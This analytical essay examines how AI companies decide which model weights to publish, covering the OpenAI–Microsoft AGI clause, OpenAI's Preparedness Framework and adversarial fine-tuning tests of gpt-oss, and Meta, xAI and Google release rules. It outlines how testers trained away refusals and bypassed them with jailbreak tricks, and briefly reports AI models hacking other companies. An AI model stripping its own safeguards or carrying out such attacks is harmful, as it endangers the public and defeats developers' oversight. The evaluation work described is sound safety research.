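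Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and notes that The Verge agreed. That is almost certainly right for the payments, and exclusivity no longer has an end point to dispute. The research rights are less clear. Under the October terms, they last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first, and the April announcement covers only the licence for "models and products". The panel may therefore still have a role in determining when the research rights end.

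OpenAI said the change made the arrangement more predictable, which is believable given the clause's history. In 2019 the vague definition hardly mattered, because neither side expected to use it. As the models improved and revenue grew, more money depended on how each ambiguity was resolved, and both companies had to plan around a verdict that neither could predict. With a date, no one has to define AGI or judge whether it has been reached. The October agreement had also made the change easier by extending Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models, which left mainly financial terms dependent on AGI.

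But a date can't do everything the original trigger did. In 2019 OpenAI intended to license only pre-AGI technology, which would have kept its most powerful systems out of a commercial deal. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had rights to those systems too. A date would have the same limitation in a rule for open-weight models. The companies could protect sales by requiring OpenAI to wait a certain number of months before publishing a model, but a waiting period alone is not enough to prevent harm, because a model that can help design a pathogen is no less capable a year later.

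### What an open-weight clause would have to specify

If the companies wanted a capability test for open weights that they could apply without renegotiating the partnership each time, they would first have to specify the measure in much more detail than the AGI definition did. A model's score can change with the tools it may use and how long it may reason before answering. OpenAI would want a low score to stay under a ceiling, so it would have an incentive to choose settings that weaken the model's performance. The clause should count the highest score that a competent tester can obtain, including after fine-tuning if the aim is to limit what downloaders can do.

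A relative ceiling also needs a reference model. It could be the best closed model OpenAI sells, the best one from any company, or the best one OpenAI has trained but not released. If it were OpenAI's best unreleased model, OpenAI could raise its own ceiling by training a stronger model without selling it. If it were the best from any company, a rival's launch could allow OpenAI to publish a model that still competed with its own paid products, which Microsoft would presumably want to avoid. OpenAI's best model on sale is therefore the most sensible choice for a commercial ceiling.

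Neither company is a good tester, since OpenAI benefits from a pass and Microsoft may benefit from a failure. An outside tester would need the actual weights that OpenAI plans to publish, because the version on its hosted service might behave differently. The companies must also agree on a date for the comparison and write it into the clause. Otherwise, if a model fails in March but a stronger closed model goes on sale in June, it would be unclear whether OpenAI can use the June comparison. The publication date is the obvious choice for a commercial rule, because that is when the open model starts to compete.

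Disputes over releasing weights need stricter handling than disputes under the AGI clause did. OpenAI could have repaid Microsoft if an AGI panel had wrongly ended the revenue share, but it cannot recall released weights, so it should have to hold publication while an objection is pending. Without a deadline, Microsoft could block any release by objecting. A workable clause might give Microsoft 14 days to object and the tester another 30 to decide, after which OpenAI could publish unless the tester had found a failure.

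Finally, the companies need a way to revise the test. Benchmarks become useless once every strong model gets nearly full marks, and the organisation that maintains one can change or abandon it. The contract should therefore name a substitute, or someone with authority to choose one. Otherwise the companies would have to renegotiate if the test broke, and OpenAI or Microsoft could demand something unrelated in exchange for fixing it.

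### A worked example with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The following clause is an illustration, and there is no evidence that the real contract resembles it. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's flagship closed model of that name a score of 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, one point equals 0.8 months of progress.

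Under the first version, OpenAI may publish a model that scores at least 15 points below the best closed model on sale. In September 2026 that model is GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167, so the ceiling is 152. The best score rises by 15 points a year, so the best model that OpenAI may publish is about a year behind. Under the second version, the ceiling is always 150. That is 17 points below GPT-6 Astra's score, a delay of 13.6 months (17 ÷ 15 × 12).

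The two versions therefore look almost interchangeable on the day the companies sign, but they soon separate if the trend continues:

| September | Best closed model | Relative ceiling | Delay under relative ceiling | Fixed ceiling | Delay under fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 167 | 152 | 12 months | 150 | 13.6 months |
| 2027 | 182 | 167 | 12 months | 150 | 25.6 months |
| 2028 | 197 | 182 | 12 months | 150 | 37.6 months |

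These delays show how far the best publishable model is behind the best closed one. The two ceilings differ more in how they affect a particular model. OpenAI could publish GPT-6 Astra in September 2027 under the relative ceiling, but never under the fixed one unless the companies revised the clause.

A relative ceiling produces a steady 12-month delay only if progress is steady. The same 15-point gap would mean a delay of 18 months at 10 points a year and nine months at 20. The ceiling would also move in jumps, because it changes only when someone launches a better closed model. If a model's index score were three points too low, OpenAI could publish the model about two and a half months early. Epoch AI may also revise old scores as it adds benchmarks, so the clause would have to name the edition of the index that counts.

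If other developers' open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models, a 12-month delay would limit OpenAI to releasing models weaker than those people can already download. In that case, also requiring OpenAI to beat the best existing open-weight model would leave it with nothing to release.

For a purely commercial rule, the companies could avoid most of these problems by writing the 12 months directly into the contract and counting from the date OpenAI first sells a model. They would still need a capability test for models OpenAI trained specifically for open release, because those would have no earlier sale date.

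## OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for open release, and it has explained its tests of their dangers in far more detail than its deal with Microsoft. Altman announced in March 2025 that the company would publish its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July it postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and on 5 August it published the weights. It based the tests it ran in the meantime on its frontier safety framework, which it had rewritten that April.

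### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

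| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
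| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

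The framework's rules on safeguards come close to banning the release of a High model's weights, though the framework doesn't explicitly forbid it. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these holds once the weights are public, so in practice an open-weight model has to stay below High.

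Testers must also try to draw out as much capability from a model as an attacker could, which for open weights includes fine-tuning it. OpenAI previously judged its safeguards by re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, but now calls that approach flawed.

### Who applies the levels

OpenAI first runs automated tests, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, which might involve outside experts. It does not have to follow the scores, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

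The group only advises. Altman, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision on each release, and can do so without waiting for the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. The executive with the most commercial responsibility for launching a model therefore also decides whether it is safe enough, so the board's Safety and Security Committee is an important check on him.

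### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

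The provision lowers the required safeguards without changing the High level. For open weights this distinction hardly matters, because the required safeguards are what stops OpenAI from publishing a High model. If a rival sold access to a High model with weak filters, OpenAI could not use that to justify publishing weights, since even a weakly filtered service is more protective than a public download. But if the rival had published the weights, OpenAI could argue that publishing another High model adds little risk and that its own is somewhat harder to misuse, perhaps because its refusals take more work to remove. Such a small difference would protect hardly anyone, but the framework doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI has to be.

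### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone retrained it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers object that this tests only the version the developer releases. They trained away the model's refusals and also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. This is adversarial fine-tuning, which they call "malicious fine-tuning". They did not release the altered weights and described their procedure only in outline.

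OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It did no adversarial fine-tuning for self-improvement, because it considered the model far from High capability in that area and doubted that a little extra training would change this. It also left out gpt-oss-20b, the weaker of the two models.

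According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the unmodified model did not reach the company's warning scores for High in any of the three areas. OpenAI then used the fine-tuning experiments to answer two further questions:

- Could attackers fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

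Unlike the High level, which is a fixed limit, the comparison with open models is a relative test. The Preparedness Framework does not require it for a model below High, so OpenAI appears to have added it for this release. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have held gpt-oss back for failing this test alone.

### The fixed ceiling

In both areas, Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a strong closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed on their four biology tests.

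| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
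| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in real experiments | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On the Gryphon test, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still fell short of human experts on ProtocolQA, even after extra training on that type of task.

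Zhang gives a different figure for Tacit Knowledge, with gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. He may be describing a different version of gpt-oss. By either figure, gpt-oss and o3 were practically tied on that test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the models on hacking puzzles from public competitions and on five simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks,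 so refusals were not hiding any ability that fine-tuning could expose.

An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace's group estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded team searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but would probably deter someone trying to avoid notice on a live network.

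The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss is on the whole no better, then gpt-oss is below High too. But METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time. The comparison therefore leaves a comfortable margin below High in cybersecurity but only a thin one in biology.

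### The relative ceiling

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance it. The clearest evidence that it adds some comes from TroubleshootingBench, where even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than the open models it was compared with. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

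The model card's introduction is a little more reassuring than the paper, and less careful. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that at least one existing open model came close to the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. In the paper, OpenAI wrote that a rival scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests, but was referring to the version without adversarial fine-tuning. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because the paper also reports that the fine-tuned version was only marginally ahead on several tests.

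The comparison was also unequal, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competing models. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 would presumably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning. The comparison therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is safer than understating it when deciding whether to publish.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in its biology tests. Its cybersecurity tests compared it with o3 instead, so they can't show how much the release added to what attackers could already download. For cybersecurity, OpenAI relied on a fixed capability threshold, and since gpt-oss was well below it, the missing comparison probably didn't affect the decision to release.

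### What outside reviewers changed

METR and other outside reviewers examined the method before the release, starting from a draft that described a trial on o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although METR's table adds up to eight.

ProtocolQA received the most attention because it was the only one of the four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a mistake in it could have changed whether a model was judged High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss extra training for this kind of task, described the attacker it had in mind, and reported results for a version with only its refusals removed. The last change helps readers tell whether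 a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

OpenAI did not give METR clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It first replied that it makes a holistic decision. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. OpenAI may well keep these thresholds fixed, but nobody outside the company can check whether they change from one model to the next.

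The review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR also did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

### Did OpenAI try hard enough?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools simple. Someone who wants to misuse gpt-oss has years to improve on both.

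Few attackers can match OpenAI's training methods. OpenAI tried several approaches in cybersecurity, and none of the additional ones raised scores by more than four percentage points. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks, so an attacker would probably struggle to fix these problems cheaply. This argument is strong for cybersecurity but weaker for biology, where fine-tuning raised several scores substantially.

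OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. This reduction seems to have achieved little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training the model on the missing material. But they did not test this, and elsewhere they list this omission as a reason their tests may have underestimated the model.

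METR points out that OpenAI did not consider attackers with more resources than the one it had imagined. A biology start-up, for example, could do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish the result, and someone with far less money could then build on it. In that case, the imagined attacker's budget would be a poor guide to the danger.

The tests also may not measure the right thing. OpenAI defines High in biology by what a novice could do with the model's help, but it tested the model's answers and did not watch novices use it. A model that can't find the error in a procedure probably can't help a novice who is stuck on it, so low scores are still informative. High scores are less informative because a novice with a correct answer may still lack the skill to use it.

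### Better tools and stronger rivals

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. The company promises to reassess its evaluations as methods improve, but if it found that it had underestimated gpt-oss, it could do little more than warn people. A model's test results therefore have to be far enough below the ceiling to allow for future improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI has not announced how large a margin it wants.

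By the time better methods exist, attackers will probably have better models to use them on, so few will bother with gpt-oss. It would then add little to the danger, provided other developers had published more dangerous models, but it could still reach High with the better methods.

A relative ceiling also rises with every release. Suppose each new open model is allowed to score four points higher on some test than the best existing one. That is about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing in SecureBio's results. After five releases, the best open model would be 20 points better, although no single release added much. The comparison group can also change within weeks. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them in its analysis of gpt-oss.

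Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. The High ceiling would stop the gradual rise if OpenAI kept to it. But the provision on rivals could allow an exception once another developer had published a High model, which is when a fixed limit would be most useful.

### The ceiling since July 2025

OpenAI's closed models have since moved well past the capability level at which it could publish their weights. In July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, the company treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities.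 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical in cybersecurity.

If OpenAI still reasons as it did about gpt-oss, it can't publish a model as capable in biology as ChatGPT Agent, even if Astra is much more capable. Because this limit is fixed, each new generation of closed models widens the gap between OpenAI's best model and the best one it could publish.

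OpenAI could keep publishing small models for a while, but Wallace's group warned that even these may reach the High capability level if progress continues. It could instead try to build a model that is good at most things but bad at biology, though the gpt-oss results are discouraging because cutting the biology data made no visible difference. Keeping a model bad at cybersecurity would probably be even harder, because finding flaws in software is part of being a good programmer. Wallace's group hopes for methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and for better defences across society.

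OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical capability when it could not rule that out. If it were equally cautious about open weights, it would publish a model only after ruling out High capability, including after fine-tuning. The gpt-oss tests came reasonably close to ruling this out in cybersecurity, but not in biology, where the fine-tuned model performed about as well as one near the threshold.

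These rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could use the revision to add an explicit rule for open weights and publish the scores that count as High. It could also loosen the conditions for matching a rival, particularly if outside tests of published Chinese models find dangerous capabilities.

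### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025, OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI can therefore publish specialised versions of gpt-oss without repeating the whole assessment, but a more capable successor would need new tests.

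OpenAI's list of releases since July 2026 includes no open-weight models. This may be because the High ceiling now rules out most of the models OpenAI would want to publish, or because the company prefers to sell them.

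## Publishing smaller or older models: Meta, xAI and Google

Testing a model for dangerous skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, takes weeks, and people can still dispute the result. A company can roughly limit the capability of the models it releases with much less work by publishing only its small models, or only models it has already replaced. These are usually weaker than its best ones, and anyone can check a launch date or a parameter count (the number of weights in a model). But neither directly shows whether a model is dangerous.

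Google publishes its small Gemma models and keeps its larger Gemini models closed. Elon Musk's company xAI has published old versions of its Grok models. For years Meta published its best models on the day it launched them, and it has since used both approaches. It also has a written framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to keep the promise it made at the Seoul summit. It plainly wanted to continue publishing weights. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, it called open-sourcing AI essential to American leadership and said it would consider a model's benefits as well as its catastrophic risks.

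The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and then worked out "threat scenarios", which are ways someone could bring them about with a model's help. In one, a model breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. In another, people with little or moderate skill obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta sorted models into three levels, whose consequences TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* summarised:

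| Level | What the model could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario | Meta stops development if it can't reduce the risk |
| High | Help significantly with a scenario, but not enough to carry it out | Meta does not release the model in that state |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Meta can release it, after considering how |

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the word "uniquely" narrowed Meta's thresholds and was unclear. If a model is compared with other AI models, then when two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, neither model uniquely enables anything. If it is compared only with tools that existed before such models, both could reach the Critical threshold.

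This ambiguity matters less for open weights because Meta would already have had to hold back a model at the High level, which required only significant help. High was therefore the practical limit for publishing weights, as it is at OpenAI.

### The 2026 version

In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model is now High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and the word "uniquely" now appears only at the Critical level. Meta also added a third area of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer test or monitor an AI system reliably.

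Some of the changes make the ceiling stricter. The network in the break-in scenario now needs only typical security for its kind, so a weaker model could qualify. Meta also compares the cost and time of a cyberattack with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so it can't discount a model's effect because a rival has already released a similar one. For example, if an attack costs $1 million without AI, $60,000 with a rival's published model and $50,000 with Meta's new model, Meta has to count the saving to the attacker as $950,000 rather than $10,000.

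Meta weakened its promise to stop development. In version 1.1 of its first framework, it wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached Critical and the company could not mitigate the risk. In the matching sentence of the 2026 version, Meta promises only the measures in a table, which allow development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the document, Meta requires safeguards that bring the risk down to Moderate before work continues, so the change may be smaller than it looks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish such changes from sensible revisions unless companies publish a change log.

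Meta's cybersecurity test is unusually specific. Testers give the model simple hacking puzzles, sorted into categories, and ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. This threshold is quite easy to reach. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model could solve 75% of them by succeeding on only 13% of its individual attempts. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High, and Meta withholds it until testers have tried it on harder tasks. It stays High if, for example, in at least one of ten attempts it gets through a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.

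If Meta is considering publishing the weights, its testers must also fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. They must assume that attackers will do the same. OpenAI took essentially the same approach with gpt-oss.

The biology rules fit open weights less well. Meta's example of what it would accept from a model above Moderate is a refusal test. The model must respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Up to 60% of requests that use these tricks could therefore succeed, which is lax even for a hosted service. Under Meta's own assumption about attackers, a published model's refusals would also have to survive fine-tuning, which no developer knows how to guarantee.

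Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, approves each release. He also leads the development of the models, which gives him a conflict of interest like Altman's at OpenAI.

### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

In July 2024, Meta did not limit its open releases to smaller or older models. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) announced the release of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, and called it the first open-source model at the frontier. Meta could do this because it earned its money from advertising. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes his argument from that year that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue". But according to Dataconomy, he also told a podcast in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if there were "some qualitative change" in what a model could do and openness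 no longer seemed responsible.

He repeated the caveat more prominently in July 2025, writing in a statement about superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By then Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Wang, and formed a new unit to build stronger models. Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

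Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with a single graphics card. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay and promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he considered control of AI by a single entity the biggest risk. He also wanted American companies to catch up with Chinese ones in open models. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) quotes his complaint that American labs face more restrictions on training data.

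These general reasons for publishing models don't explain how Meta decided which models to open and which to keep closed, and that division soon changed. On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3 but still planned to publish those of 1.2.

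Meta kept the promise on 15 October, just over nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training and that the stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's paid API.

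Meta announced that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It called the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. This name is new, so the rules may differ from April's. Meta included detailed results in the documentation released with the weights, but said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". If outside experts find a mistake in that report, it will be too late to prevent the release.

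In the August essay, Zuckerberg also promised a check on Wang's authority. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could help if the directors get the test results before publication and have their own technical advice. The October announcement does not mention their approval.

Some critics doubt that any such arrangement is enough. After AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked in Fortune (2026) why Meta thought anyone could control much smarter ones. He objects to building superintelligence at all, but his objection applies especially to open weights, because the developer can't shut down a downloaded copy that misbehaves.

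### xAI's old models and Google's small ones

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would publish each previous version once the next was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be mature enough for xAI to publish Grok 2 within a few months. xAI published Grok 2 that August, six months after he spoke and about a year after the model's launch. The company was already selling Grok 4 by then, so the published model was two generations old instead of one. Musk then said xAI would publish Grok 3 in about six months. xAI had published the first Grok in March 2024, only about four months after its November 2023 launch and less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

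The rule as Musk put it depends on product launches and includes no safety test. xAI does have a safety framework, which it updated three days before it published Grok 2. The framework (xAI, 2025) lists public tests of virology, laboratory procedures and hacking, but its only numerical limit for weapons is that a system must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Filters that block dangerous conversations help a system meet this limit, so a passing score for the hosted service would not show that the weights are safe to publish.

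xAI's framework contains better evidence on cybersecurity. The company reports that outside testers found its models less able than a human professional at realistic attacks involving several steps. That is a finding about capability, so it would carry over to published weights if the testers had tried hard enough to draw the skill out. It concerned the models of August 2025, however, and xAI would need new tests before applying it to a later Grok.

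Google separates its open models from its closed ones mainly by size. The largest version of Gemma 3, published in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters. Google built the family with the same research as its closed Gemini 2.0 models. The company said it often uses tests of stronger models to help assess weaker ones. Because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics, Google also tested whether the model could help someone make harmful substances, and reported a low risk.

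OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with o3. The inference works only while the stronger model is below the danger level. Once Gemini crosses that level, Gemma could be above or below it, so Google would have to test Gemma directly.

The releases so far suggest a different dividing line in each case:

| Published model | Date of weights | Stronger models still closed | Apparent dividing line |
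|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | None announced | None |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | Size |
| Grok 2 | August 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Age |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Size |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder | Capability or age |

### Size as a criterion

A size limit must specify whether it counts all of a model's parameters or only those used for each token (a word or part of a word). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion per token. It is a "mixture of experts": each specialised layer contains 256 small networks, and the model uses eight of them at a time. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a user needs, while the active number determines how much calculation each token takes. A limit of 100 billion parameters would forbid this model if it counted the total,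 but allow it if it counted only active parameters.

A model's size is also less of a financial barrier than it used to be. When compressed to one byte per parameter, as is common, the weights take up about 816 gigabytes. Meta designed the release to run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. These are expensive, but a small company or a determined individual could buy them. Under the April framework, Meta may count an attacker's costs as a barrier when it assesses risk, but those costs can fall after publication even if the model doesn't change.

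Small models are improving quickly, too. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training data, so a tenfold saving could mean a model a tenth of the size trained on the same data, or one about a third of the size trained on a third of the data. A fixed size limit that excluded models as capable as Maverick one year might therefore allow them the next.

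Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Zuckerberg recommended Llama 3.1 405B for this in 2024 and defended the practice again in his August 2026 essay. If he is right about its value, a small model's danger depends partly on which larger models its developer can distill, and publishing a large model helps other developers improve their small ones. Size is useful for deciding which models to test first, but it can't reliably replace testing.

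### What a delay achieves

A rule that a company must wait, say, a year before publishing a model delays the release of every capability but, unlike a fixed ceiling, permanently blocks none. Whether the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. In cybersecurity, software companies can run the hosted model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds before attackers get an unrestricted copy. Meta's April framework suggests giving major software providers and security firms this kind of early access. The benefit is incomplete because many organisations install fixes late and programmers keep introducing new flaws. Biology has no comparable fix. Governments could use the year to stockpile treatments or require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, but a year is short for either, and they might do neither.

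Delaying the release of open models can also harm defenders. Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend against an attack by an OpenAI model, because the closed models restricted security work. If the best open model had been a year older, Hugging Face's defence might have been worse.

A single company's delay also gains time only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model first. In Meta's own comparison, reported by Arab 48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85, though Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Holding back Muse Spark 1.2 for another six months would therefore have kept little coding ability from attackers, and would have mattered only for dangerous skills in which Meta's model was better.

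### Commercial and safety motives

A company could keep its best model closed and publish an old one either to protect sales or to prevent harm, so the pattern alone doesn't reveal the motive. The details suggest that money explains most of these decisions. xAI's stated rule depends entirely on whether it has a newer product. Meta now sells access to its strongest models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open releases cost it no revenue no longer holds. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is free for many developers but limits commercial use, which protects Meta from competitors but does very little to stop criminals.

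The launch of Muse Spark 1.3 supports the same conclusion. Meta released the model to the public while still undecided about whether to release its weights, and did not claim that the model had failed a safety test for open release. Meta could have been waiting for such a test, but it could equally have been waiting to see how well the model sold.

Safety probably influenced how Meta prepared Muse Spark Open more than which model it chose. The extra safety training cost money and may account for some of the nine weeks. Gemma is harder to classify. Small models are useful on phones and laptops, where Gemini is too large to run, so Google has a commercial reason to publish them regardless of its test results. The tests Google reported for Gemma 3 found a low risk, so it did not have to choose between safety and sales.

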